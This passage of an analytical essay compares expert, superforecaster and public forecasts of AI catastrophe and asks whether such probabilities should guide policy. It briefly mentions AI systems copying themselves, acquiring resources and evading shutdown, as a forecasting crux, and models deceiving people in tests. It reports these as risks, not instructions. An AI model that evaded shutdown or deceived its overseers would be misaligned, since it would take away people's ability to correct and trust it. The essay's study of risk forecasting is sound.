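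The scoring was fairly generous. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats and left out statements too vague to judge. They counted a technology as available if a complete system had passed its tests anywhere in the world, even if no army used it. They had a good reason, since whether armies adopt a weapon depends on politics and war, which they thought people should forecast separately from the technology. Hinton's forecast about radiologists went wrong because it didn't separate adoption from technology. But this scoring rule means that the 76% measures only whether something could be built, which corresponds to the first of Carlsmith's six premises.

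These studies are evidence that some people can foresee technology more than ten years ahead, at least in computing. But none of them compares experts with laypeople, so they don't show how much more weight an expert's forecast deserves.

### Old predictions of human-level AI

A well-known comparison of expert and non-expert predictions about AI turned out to contain a mistake. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions, some decades old, of when AI would match human intelligence. Over a third put it between 15 and 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, which would support Tarar's argument.

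In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, reported that this second finding came from a misread spreadsheet. The spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column showing how each prediction was justified, and had taken "expert authority" to mean that the person was an expert. An AI researcher who gave a detailed argument could be counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on a researcher's opinion could be counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

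AI Impacts also grouped the predictions by occupation and found that researchers working specifically on human-level AI expected it considerably sooner than other AI researchers did. This could be because they knew more about it, or because people who think a goal is close are more likely to work on it. Sempere describes the same selection effect among people who study AI risk.

Even a correct spreadsheet couldn't have shown who was more accurate, because Armstrong and Sotala compared how far ahead people placed human-level AI. Two groups can give the same dates because both are guessing or because one has copied the other. The predictions are also hard to score fairly. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, was plainly wrong when he wrote in 1965 that machines would be able within twenty years to do any work a man can do. But accurate predictions can't be confirmed until people agree that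 human-level AI has arrived, and until then every prediction whose date has passed counts as a failure. A list of failed predictions collected before then will make AI experts look prone to predicting too early, even if many of them had the date about right.

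## Surveys and panels on AI catastrophe

Nobody can yet score forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100, so people can only compare them with each other. Surveys can measure how much the estimates vary, whether they are coherent, and whether people change them after hearing an argument. They can't show who is right, because a group that agrees on 5% may be as far from the truth as a group that disagrees.

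Surveys can put a lower limit on people's errors even when the right answer is unknown. If one person says 1% and another says 4%, at least one of them is off by a factor of two or more. In general, if two answers differ by a factor of *k*, at least one is off by a factor of √*k* or more. The rule also applies when a group gives two different answers to what is really the same question.

### The tournament's estimates for 2100

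The most detailed comparison comes from the 2022 tournament on existential risk, whose participants were 89 superforecasters, 32 AI experts and 48 experts on other dangers such as nuclear war. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity (about 800 million people today) within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

In the AI results that Hadshar wrote up with the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. The table shows the median estimates for extinction caused by AI.

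| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Public | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |

The public's figures come from a separate survey of 912 college graduates, according to Mandel (2023) in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*. Mandel adds that the experts on other dangers also gave 2% for 2100.

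These medians seem at first to support Tarar. The AI experts' median is 3% and the public's is 2%, so how a reader weights the two groups makes little difference. Ezra Karger, who led the research, also recalled wondering whether the tournament had taught him anything he couldn't have learned from random people on the internet, in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

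Estimates varied enormously within each group, which the medians don't show. Most of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty. Their estimates for 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude, so at least one expert was off by a factor of 100,000 or more. Some of this spread doesn't matter in practice, because few people would act differently on a risk of one in a billion than on one in a trillion. But the spread for 2100 does matter, and knowledge of AI didn't reduce it. Mandel notes that the middle half of the AI experts' estimates spanned more percentage points than the middle half of the other experts' or the superforecasters' estimates.

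The label "AI expert" was also fairly loose. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. About 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the selection effect that Sempere describes may have raised the experts' median.

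Estimates of catastrophic risk depend as much on how catastrophe is defined as on who is asked. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI in late 2025. They thought that if nothing changed, 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The tournament's AI experts had put AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.35%. But the later study's examples of a catastrophic outcome were a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. A single bad cyberattack might cost that much without killing anyone, so neither estimate is much evidence for or against the other.

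### How stable the public's answer is

The public's 2% estimate depended on how the institute asked the question. Karger's team asked the same people again, this time showing them a list of eight or ten unlikely events with their true probabilities. The median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 fell from 2% to one in 30 million. The two answers differ by a factor of 600,000, so at least one of them is wrong by a factor of almost 800 or more.

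The lower answer isn't necessarily better. When the researchers removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several people chose the smallest one left. They seem to have meant that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list, without having a particular number in mind. This resembles DellaVigna and Pope's finding that laypeople are much better at ranking things than at estimating their absolute values.

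Other polls have produced higher estimates. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that Americans' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, though the most common answer was about 1%. In a 2023 YouGov poll that set no time limit, 44% of Americans thought AI was somewhat or very likely to cause the end of the human race. The public's median therefore ranges from one in 30 million to 15%, depending on the survey, and its closeness to the experts' 3% in the tournament looks mostly like luck. Mandel also found that experts and the public agreed about the danger, but he considered the basis of their agreement unclear.

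In the tournament's public sample, people who did better on the short-range questions tended to give lower risks for 2100, so part of the 2% may have come from people who aren't used to small probabilities and treat 1% or 2% as the lowest answer available.

Experts and superforecasters might have the same problem. At the time of Karger's 2024 interview, nobody had tried the list of unlikely events on them. In the comments below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an institute employee predicted that the list would affect them less than the public, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. A commenter replied that an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still be large. Karger's example of a clever person misjudging the scale was Lina Khan, then head of the US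 Federal Trade Commission. She described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

### How wording affects AI researchers

There is better evidence on wording effects among AI researchers, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated most of the questions from its 2016 and 2022 rounds. The 2023 round is now out of date as a guide to what researchers expect, but it is still useful for testing whether their answers are consistent.

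*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. When asked how likely advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, respondents gave a median answer of 5%. The median was 10% in another version of the question, which asked how likely people's inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome. Losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second probability should have been no higher than the first.

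Each researcher saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. The error resembles the conjunction fallacy that Tversky and Kahneman found among professional forecasters. The 2022 round produced the same two medians, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A third version in 2023 limited the question to the next hundred years, and the median was again 5%.

A factor of two isn't much in this debate, and 5% and 10% are neighbouring round numbers that many people would use for "unlikely but possible". Researchers differed from each other by far more: *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that answers to the first version ran from 0% to 100%. The paper's survey of 241 language models adds little, since the models were trained on text that people wrote and their answers therefore aren't independent of human opinion.

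Wording had a much larger effect on dates. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, yet it was 69 years later. By comparison, the first date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when ChatGPT came out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects as a well-documented weakness of expert surveys.

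A researcher's probability of catastrophe by 2100 may depend on which of the two dates the question brings to mind. Someone who expects machines to outperform people at everything by 2047 has to consider half a century of possible disasters before 2100, while a date of 2116 falls after the period the question covers.

A researcher's general attitude toward AI is also a poor guide to the probability they give to catastrophe. In 2023, 68% of the researchers surveyed thought human-level AI was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

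Changing how the question was asked shifted AI researchers' estimate of the risk by a factor of two and the public's by a factor of 600,000. The comparison favours the researchers, but nobody can say by how much, because they faced a much milder test. Only the wording of their question changed, while the public saw a list of tiny probabilities.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

The tournament's organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay people for accurate forecasts made in 2022, so they used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock 2022) had proposed this method for questions that nobody can score objectively. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those whose predictions came closest earned the most.

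The method assumes that careful people tend to converge on what the evidence supports, so anyone trying to predict their answers has a reason to study the evidence too. Its weakness is that it also rewards knowing other people's opinions. A participant who thinks everyone else has overlooked something important does better by predicting their answers than by giving the one they believe is right.

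Participants with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The best fifth of superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the best fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%. Both figures are much lower than their groups' medians, but the experts' figure comes from only five people.

Hadshar explains that this is weak evidence for low estimates because superforecasters outscored experts only by predicting other superforecasters better. The two groups predicted the experts equally well. Superforecasters are a small community and often discuss forecasts with each other, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know their colleagues. There is some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also make better short-range forecasts, but none yet for long-range forecasts.

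The scores in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) show that the participants most worried about AI risk expected other people's estimates to be higher than they were. Someone who spends most of their time among people who share their worry could easily make this mistake. It suggests that the worried participants underestimate how many informed people have heard the case for AI risk and remain unconvinced, but it doesn't prove that their own estimates are too high.

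### What four months of debate achieved

Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams that mixed experts with superforecasters. They could win prizes for explanations their teammates found useful. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% over the tournament, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the ratio fell only from 12 to 8. Karger warns against reading much into the change, because other things were happening during those months. Karger and colleagues conclude that, on the long-range risks overall, neither side materially changed the other's views.

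They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely on distant questions because no result would embarrass them. As support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. A simpler explanation is that these believers expect the danger to start when AI becomes much more powerful, so they agree with everyone else about the next two years and disagree about the next eighty.

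The tournament's format probably didn't help. McCluskey, quoted in Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* on Astral Codex Ten, thought the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions. Many superforecasters told him that recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Other participants, commenting on the institute's announcement, complained of hastily written notes and teams of anonymous usernames. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the question. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

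Arguments can change the estimates of people who start with different expectations. In March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and after a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development continues unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. These people had chosen to attend and were already very worried, so the result is weak evidence about the wider public. Changing an estimate after hearing an argument isn't in itself a sign of accuracy, and neither is refusing to change it.

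### The collaboration between 22 people who disagreed

The Forecasting Research Institute next ran a smaller study on AI risk alone. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how it brought together 22 people with opposing views. The concerned participants were all domain experts, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups forecast existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse in which the population stays below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

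| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI outperforms people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes one of a broader set of very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics were as sure as the concerned group that AI would overtake people, so their scepticism didn't depend on AI staying weak. They also weren't confident that things would go well in the end, since they gave almost a one in three chance to the broader set of outcomes, which included extinction and the loss of at least half the population.

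Karger concludes that the disagreement is largely about timing. A rough calculation partly supports him. If the sceptics' 30% came from a constant yearly risk over 1,000 years, the risk before 2100 would be about 2.7%, more than 20 times their actual forecast of 0.12%. So they must think either that the danger mostly comes after 2100 or that most of it is of disasters humanity could recover from. The table doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because its last row covers both a longer period and a wider range of outcomes.

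The participants then looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds, that would be settled by 2030. The most important crux for the concerned group was whether an independent body such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would conclude that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. Another crux was whether major powers would go to war for at least a year, which the concerned group thought could set off a race to build more powerful AI.

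The sceptics agreed that METR's finding would be alarming, and it would have raised their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening by 2030, and if it didn't happen, they would only need to lower their estimate to about 0.09% to be consistent. So even the best crux would close just one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap on average. This small expected change doesn't mean the sceptics were stubborn, because they would have raised their estimate a lot if METR had made the finding.

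Neither side changed its views much during the project. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on it, and Karger thinks they understood each other's arguments by the end. This suggests that bad notes and slow replies don't fully explain the tournament's failure.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's newest project follows the same people over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) sets out a plan for monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. The experts include AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. In April and May 2026, all three groups answered questions about AI's abilities and its effects on society, but none about extinction. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results.

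The first row of the table uses Nate Silver's ten-point scale of a technology's importance. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The next two rows use METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI system can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

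| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected importance of AI by 2040 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Year in which AI reaches an eight-hour horizon | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| AI will be good for the United States over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| AI will make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
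| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

Experts and superforecasters now make similar forecasts about what AI will be able to do. The institute defined AGI as AI that beats a professional in the top tenth of their field, in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The public expects slower progress and smaller effects.

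The superforecasters moved towards the experts in nine months. Among people who answered the question about importance in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 levels, the experts' by 0.20 and the public's by 0.07. The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank from 0.36 to 0.17. New developments in AI are a likely reason, and they seem to have changed the superforecasters' views more than the tournament's arguments did, though this question was about the size of AI's impact and not its danger.

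On 8 May 2026, METR reported that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. That already exceeds the public's median forecast for the end of the year, and an increase of about 25 more minutes would exceed all three groups' medians. The forecasts were too close together for this result to show which group understands AI best. The eight-hour question will be a better test, because the public's median date is seven years later than the experts'.

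The groups differ most on whether AI will be good for people, and the experts were more optimistic than the public about its overall effect. This is some evidence against Tarar's view that experts exaggerate the dangers of their own field. The experts could still exaggerate the worst risks, since someone can expect AI to be beneficial and still see a small chance of extinction, as many researchers in the 2023 survey did. They might also be too optimistic, because many of their careers depend on AI.

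### Two readings of the disagreement

The disagreement could mean that nobody has usable knowledge of the risk. The experts' estimates for near dates cover many orders of magnitude, answers depend on the wording of the question, and months of discussion have not brought the sides closer. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. This suggests that people's estimates depend partly on how fragile they think the world is, much as views on deterrence affected the forecasts of nuclear war in 1997. If everyone is essentially guessing, Tarar is right that experts deserve no extra weight.

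But the pattern of agreement is hard to explain if everyone is guessing. Alexander points out that the tournament's experts and superforecasters gave similar answers where they had past data, such as on global warming and how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency. They split mainly over events that have never happened, and even there they disagreed much more about the level of danger than about how the dangers rank. The AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI was about five times the nuclear experts' median for extinction caused by nuclear weapons. Among the superforecasters, who judged both risks, the ratio was also about five.

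Alternatively, the groups may each have some knowledge but weigh base rates and mechanisms differently. The teams' written arguments fit this reading fairly well. Those for low estimates relied on the history of failed predictions about AI, people's tendency to defend themselves, and the difficulty of killing the millions who live in remote places. Teams arguing for high estimates pointed to possible causes of disaster, such as engineered diseases or systems that improve themselves, and noted that AI might need to succeed only once.

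A survey after the tournament asked forecasters to assume one part of the mechanism, that AGI arrives by 2070, and then forecast the risk of extinction. The first row gives the same respondents' tournament forecasts, without that assumption.

| Extinction | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 2% | 0.225% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 |
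| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 7% | 3% | 2 |

Doubts about whether AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap, because the experts' estimate is still six times as high when both groups assume it does. The groups' estimates are much closer when the forecast covers another century, as they were in the collaboration. The comparison isn't exact, since the later questions didn't require AI to be the cause of extinction. Still, the gap looks more like a disagreement about how quickly a dangerous technology leads to disaster than a difference between two sets of guesses.

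The second reading explains the evidence better, but it doesn't show which group is right. The closest evidence from scored forecasts is mixed. Knowledge of mechanisms seems to have helped the proliferation experts, but it didn't prevent Hinton's mistake about radiologists. Neither side has shown that its way of combining base rates and mechanisms works for unprecedented events.

Giving the public equal weight is difficult under either reading, because the same people gave two answers, 2% and one in 30 million, and the reader would first have to decide what the public's forecast is. Pooling the AI experts' 3% equally with the public's 2%, using the geometric mean of the odds, gives about 2.5%. Using one in 30 million instead gives about 0.003%.

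## Whether unverifiable probabilities should guide policy

An expert's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe may be better than a layperson's and still be too poor to base a law on. Suppose a structural engineer and a passer-by each guess from a photograph how heavy a lorry a bridge can carry. The engineer's guess is probably closer, but a careful council wouldn't let lorries cross based on either guess. Knowing that experts forecast better than laypeople doesn't tell us whether anyone's probability is good enough to justify a costly policy, because that also depends on the policy.

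After arguing that experts' long-range forecasts are unreliable, Tarar asks in *Red-teaming existential risk from AI* whether governments should halt progress because of risks that nobody can quantify accurately. A reader could answer no and still trust AI researchers' forecasts more than the public's. Another reader could give both groups equal weight and support strict regulation, because both estimate a worryingly high risk.

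### The case against using the numbers

In July 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a detailed case for the second claim in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay for their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They object to governments relying on such forecasts, but not to academics making them or companies using them. They argue that a state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they can't reasonably reject. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for example, would hurt people who benefit from those models. A forecaster could justify a probability to such people using past cases, a theory or personal judgment, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for AI.

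Insurers estimate a driver's accident risk from past cases. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they compare, but that is accurate enough for setting a premium. For AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

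The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that the separate steps towards extinction have precedents. AI already beats people at chess and Go, a system meant to sort data deleted it instead, and humans have driven many less capable species extinct. He suggests estimating the probability of each step and multiplying the results. His examples show that each step is possible, but calculating a base rate also requires counting the cases in which nothing went wrong, such as invasions that wiped out no species.

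Asteroid risk is the best example of an estimate from theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how big an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. Some AI forecasters similarly estimate how much computing power AGI would need by assuming that it must do about as many calculations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such assumptions far weaker than the astronomers', and point out that these assumptions don't address loss of control. However, useful forecasts don't always need a theory as exact as the one for asteroids. The proliferation experts of 1997 had no equations for a state's nuclear ambitions and still identified the likely cases well, though they had 50 years of cases to learn from.

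That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament gave and found mostly speculation, such as that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone. They conclude that forecasters' hunches are no more credible than anyone else's.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence doesn't establish this conclusion, which is a version of the first claim. Without a quantitative model, every forecast is rough, but not equally rough. They also say that anyone who uses the numbers should prefer the forecasting experts' to the AI experts', which makes little sense if all hunches are equally credible. The two groups' short-range scores in the tournament, which came out after the essay, did not differ significantly.

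People who defend probabilities for unprecedented events reply that policymakers have to judge how likely a danger is anyway, and that words do this badly. "Very unlikely" could mean 5% to one reader and one in a million to another. Numbers can also expose inconsistencies that a word like "negligible" would hide. Suppose a sceptic puts AI catastrophe at one in a million, but says she would raise this to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the power grid, which she thinks has a 1% chance. The chance of both the attack and the catastrophe is 1% × 0.1%, or one in 100,000, which is ten times her overall estimate for catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor use numbers themselves when they say that a 15% risk is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic, which implies a limit of about 0.015%.

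Defenders also dispute that forecasts are unreliable because they change. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. Those forecasters were right to keep changing their minds. But they had plenty of evidence, including Russia's earlier invasion of Ukraine and fresh news every day, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor complain that AI forecasters have very little.

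### What a track record can show about rare events

A forecaster who can't justify an estimate might point to a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that if someone famous for predicting elections said aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it, because the skill wouldn't carry over. They add that errors about rare events barely affect scores. The table shows this for two forecasts that differ by a factor of 100. Under the logarithmic rule that Tetlock and colleagues recommend, the penalty when the event doesn't happen is −ln(1 − *f*), where *f* is the forecast probability.

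| Forecast | Brier score, no event | Brier score, event | Logarithmic penalty, no event | Logarithmic penalty, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 9.2 |

If the event doesn't happen, the two Brier scores differ by only 0.0001. Saying 61% instead of 60% about an ordinary event that then happens improves a forecaster's score by 0.0079, almost 80 times as much. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every rare danger a hundredfold and still get a better overall score by being slightly more accurate on everyday questions.

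Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other does the same except when it is below 1%, and then reports 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, they calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a trillion forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the first gets the better Brier score. With the logarithmic rule, each would have to make about a hundred million.

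These figures are so large because they assume the two forecasters answer different questions, and chance differences between the questions outweigh the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, a rough calculation suggests that about 80,000 would be enough under the Brier score, or about 800 if every question concerned an event with a probability below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate their case when they call this kind of exaggeration undetectable. But the tournament scored only 38 questions, and a forecaster who passed a large enough test on floods and plane crashes might still be wrong about AI.

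They also argue that scoring pushes estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, someone who gives 0% to an event that happens gets an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has reason to report the high end of their range. The Brier score can have the opposite effect, as *The problem with the Brier score* (2004) points out. For example, if an event happens in one case in 100, always forecasting 0% gives an average score of 0.0100, while always forecasting 3% gives 0.0103. Lower Brier scores are better, so the forecaster who rules the event out does better.

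Neither rule rewards someone who knows the odds for exaggerating or dismissing a risk. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) proves that reporting the true probability gives the best expected Brier score, and the same holds for the logarithmic rule. Someone who is unsure does best to report the plain average of the risks they consider possible, as in the earlier coin toss between a 0.1% risk and a 40% risk. That average can be far above the middle value without exaggerating the risk.

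### Whether doubt is a reason to do nothing

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. One commenter objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small or that restrictions would make it worse. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, criticised the step from "nobody can predict this" to "it will be fine". He put the risk at 33%, and wrote that the argument would be bad even if AI turned out to be completely harmless.

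Someone who knows very little about a case should expect what usually happens in such cases. Without knowing any details, they should expect a flight to land safely and a lottery ticket to lose. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* argues that people who disagree about AI risk often agree about how hard the future is to predict. Their disagreement, which doubting the forecasts can't settle, is about whether AI is more like the flight, where something specific has to go wrong, or the ticket, where something specific has to go right.

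Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. They give this as their reason for discussing only biases that would inflate estimates. The position is coherent, but it concerns freedom and safety rather than the size of the risk. Tokson objects that the principle behind it, taken seriously, would invalidate a large share of existing law.

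Tokson prefers the maximin rule, under which governments choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He notes that governments already regulate pandemics, climate change and genetic modification without exact odds. But he applies the rule only where the risk of catastrophe is "nontrivial", since otherwise governments would have to prepare for alien invasions. Deciding whether a risk is trivial requires a probability. For AI, he relies on a survey in which, he says, most experts put the probability of extinction or a similar outcome at 10% or more. That is true for only one wording of the question, and the median for the others was 5%.

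Even so, governments can act on a danger they consider unlikely. A town may doubt that its river will flood this year and still build a levee. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) proposes its title as a slogan for the principle that the greater the possible damage, the less likely it has to be before people take it seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this reasoning can go too far, as in Pascal's wager, where even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. A low bar avoids this if people still ignore dangers below some probability. Restrictions can also do great harm, for example by delaying a medical treatment, so caution about AI doesn't always favour them.

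### Belief and plausibility

A policymaker can't tell from a single probability how much evidence is behind it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) explains an alternative with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two without. Based on those sides, the probability of rolling a star is one in three. But only one of the six sides definitely has a star, and as many as four might. Lohn calls 1/6 the Belief in a star and 4/6 its Plausibility. The gap between them represents ignorance, and it would disappear if someone looked at the other three sides.

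For AI, Lohn suggests dividing 100% between certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Belief is the first share, and Plausibility is the first plus the third. An expert who says 25% might mean 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance. Another might mean 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance, and still say 25% because a quarter of the evidence they have points to catastrophe. The second expert's answer is a much better reason to fund research.

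Lohn's method can also combine experts. He imagines two who put catastrophe at 15% and 20%. Suppose that they have independent evidence, and that each means the rest as certainty that there will be no catastrophe. Multiplying their shares gives:

- both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%
- both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%
- they conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 29%

Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 3% + 29%, or 32%. Dempster's rule drops the conflict and rescales the rest, so both figures become 3/71, or 4.2%. The table shows how much the answer depends on what the experts meant and how far the analyst trusts them.

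| Assumption about the experts' 15% and 20% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| 30% reliable, and both judged the same evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

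The last row probably fits the debate about AI best, because most experts rely on the same published evidence. Logarithmic pooling works much like an average, so it doesn't count that evidence twice.

Dempster's 4.2% is lower than either expert's estimate because the calculation treats 50% as the starting point, which makes 15% and 20% look like evidence against catastrophe. If both experts had started at 5% and moved up after seeing independent evidence, Bayes' rule would combine their estimates to about 46%. An analyst who doesn't know where the experts started could therefore be off by a factor of ten. Lohn accepts that different rules can give strange and varied results, and that these figures are attempts to quantify the unknowable. He advises policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe.

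Experts can contribute more to those two questions than to a bare probability. An AI researcher can describe how often models deceive people in tests and admit to knowing little about how governments would react. A layperson with no evidence either way would answer 0% for, 0% against and 100% ignorance. Under both Yager's and Dempster's rules, adding that answer leaves the expert's figures unchanged. Equal weighting would require the layperson to invent a number and would then move the result towards it.

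### Policies that do acceptably across many estimates

Policymakers can also ask which policies would have acceptable results under most of the estimates. Lempert (2025), in *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?*, argues that experts should shift from predicting the future to helping find policies that work well whatever happens. Analysts who use this approach, known as robust decision making, test a policy against many possible futures, look for those in which it fails, and revise it. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes doing this for AI with thousands of scenarios.

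In a much simpler hypothetical example, a catastrophe would cause $100 trillion of damage. A programme of testing and incident reporting costs $5 billion and cuts the risk by a fifth, while a long pause in AI development costs $3 trillion and cuts it by three-fifths. The table shows each policy's cost plus the remaining expected damage, in billions of dollars.

| Policy | If the risk is 0.01% | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 10% |
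|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Testing and reporting | 13 | 805 | 8,005 |
| Long pause | 3,004 | 3,400 | 7,000 |

Testing is the best policy when the risk is between 0.025% and about 7.5%. Below that range doing nothing is better, and above it the pause is better. Testing is still nearly best at 0.01%, and at 10% it is about $1 trillion worse than the pause, while choosing wrongly between the other two policies could cost about $3 trillion. The tournament's superforecasters and AI experts gave median estimates of 0.38% and 3% for extinction by 2100. Both are within the range, so in this example a government could choose testing without deciding which group to believe. It would have to decide whom to believe if it took seriously the 20% that the concerned group gave in the later collaboration, because the pause is better at that level of risk.

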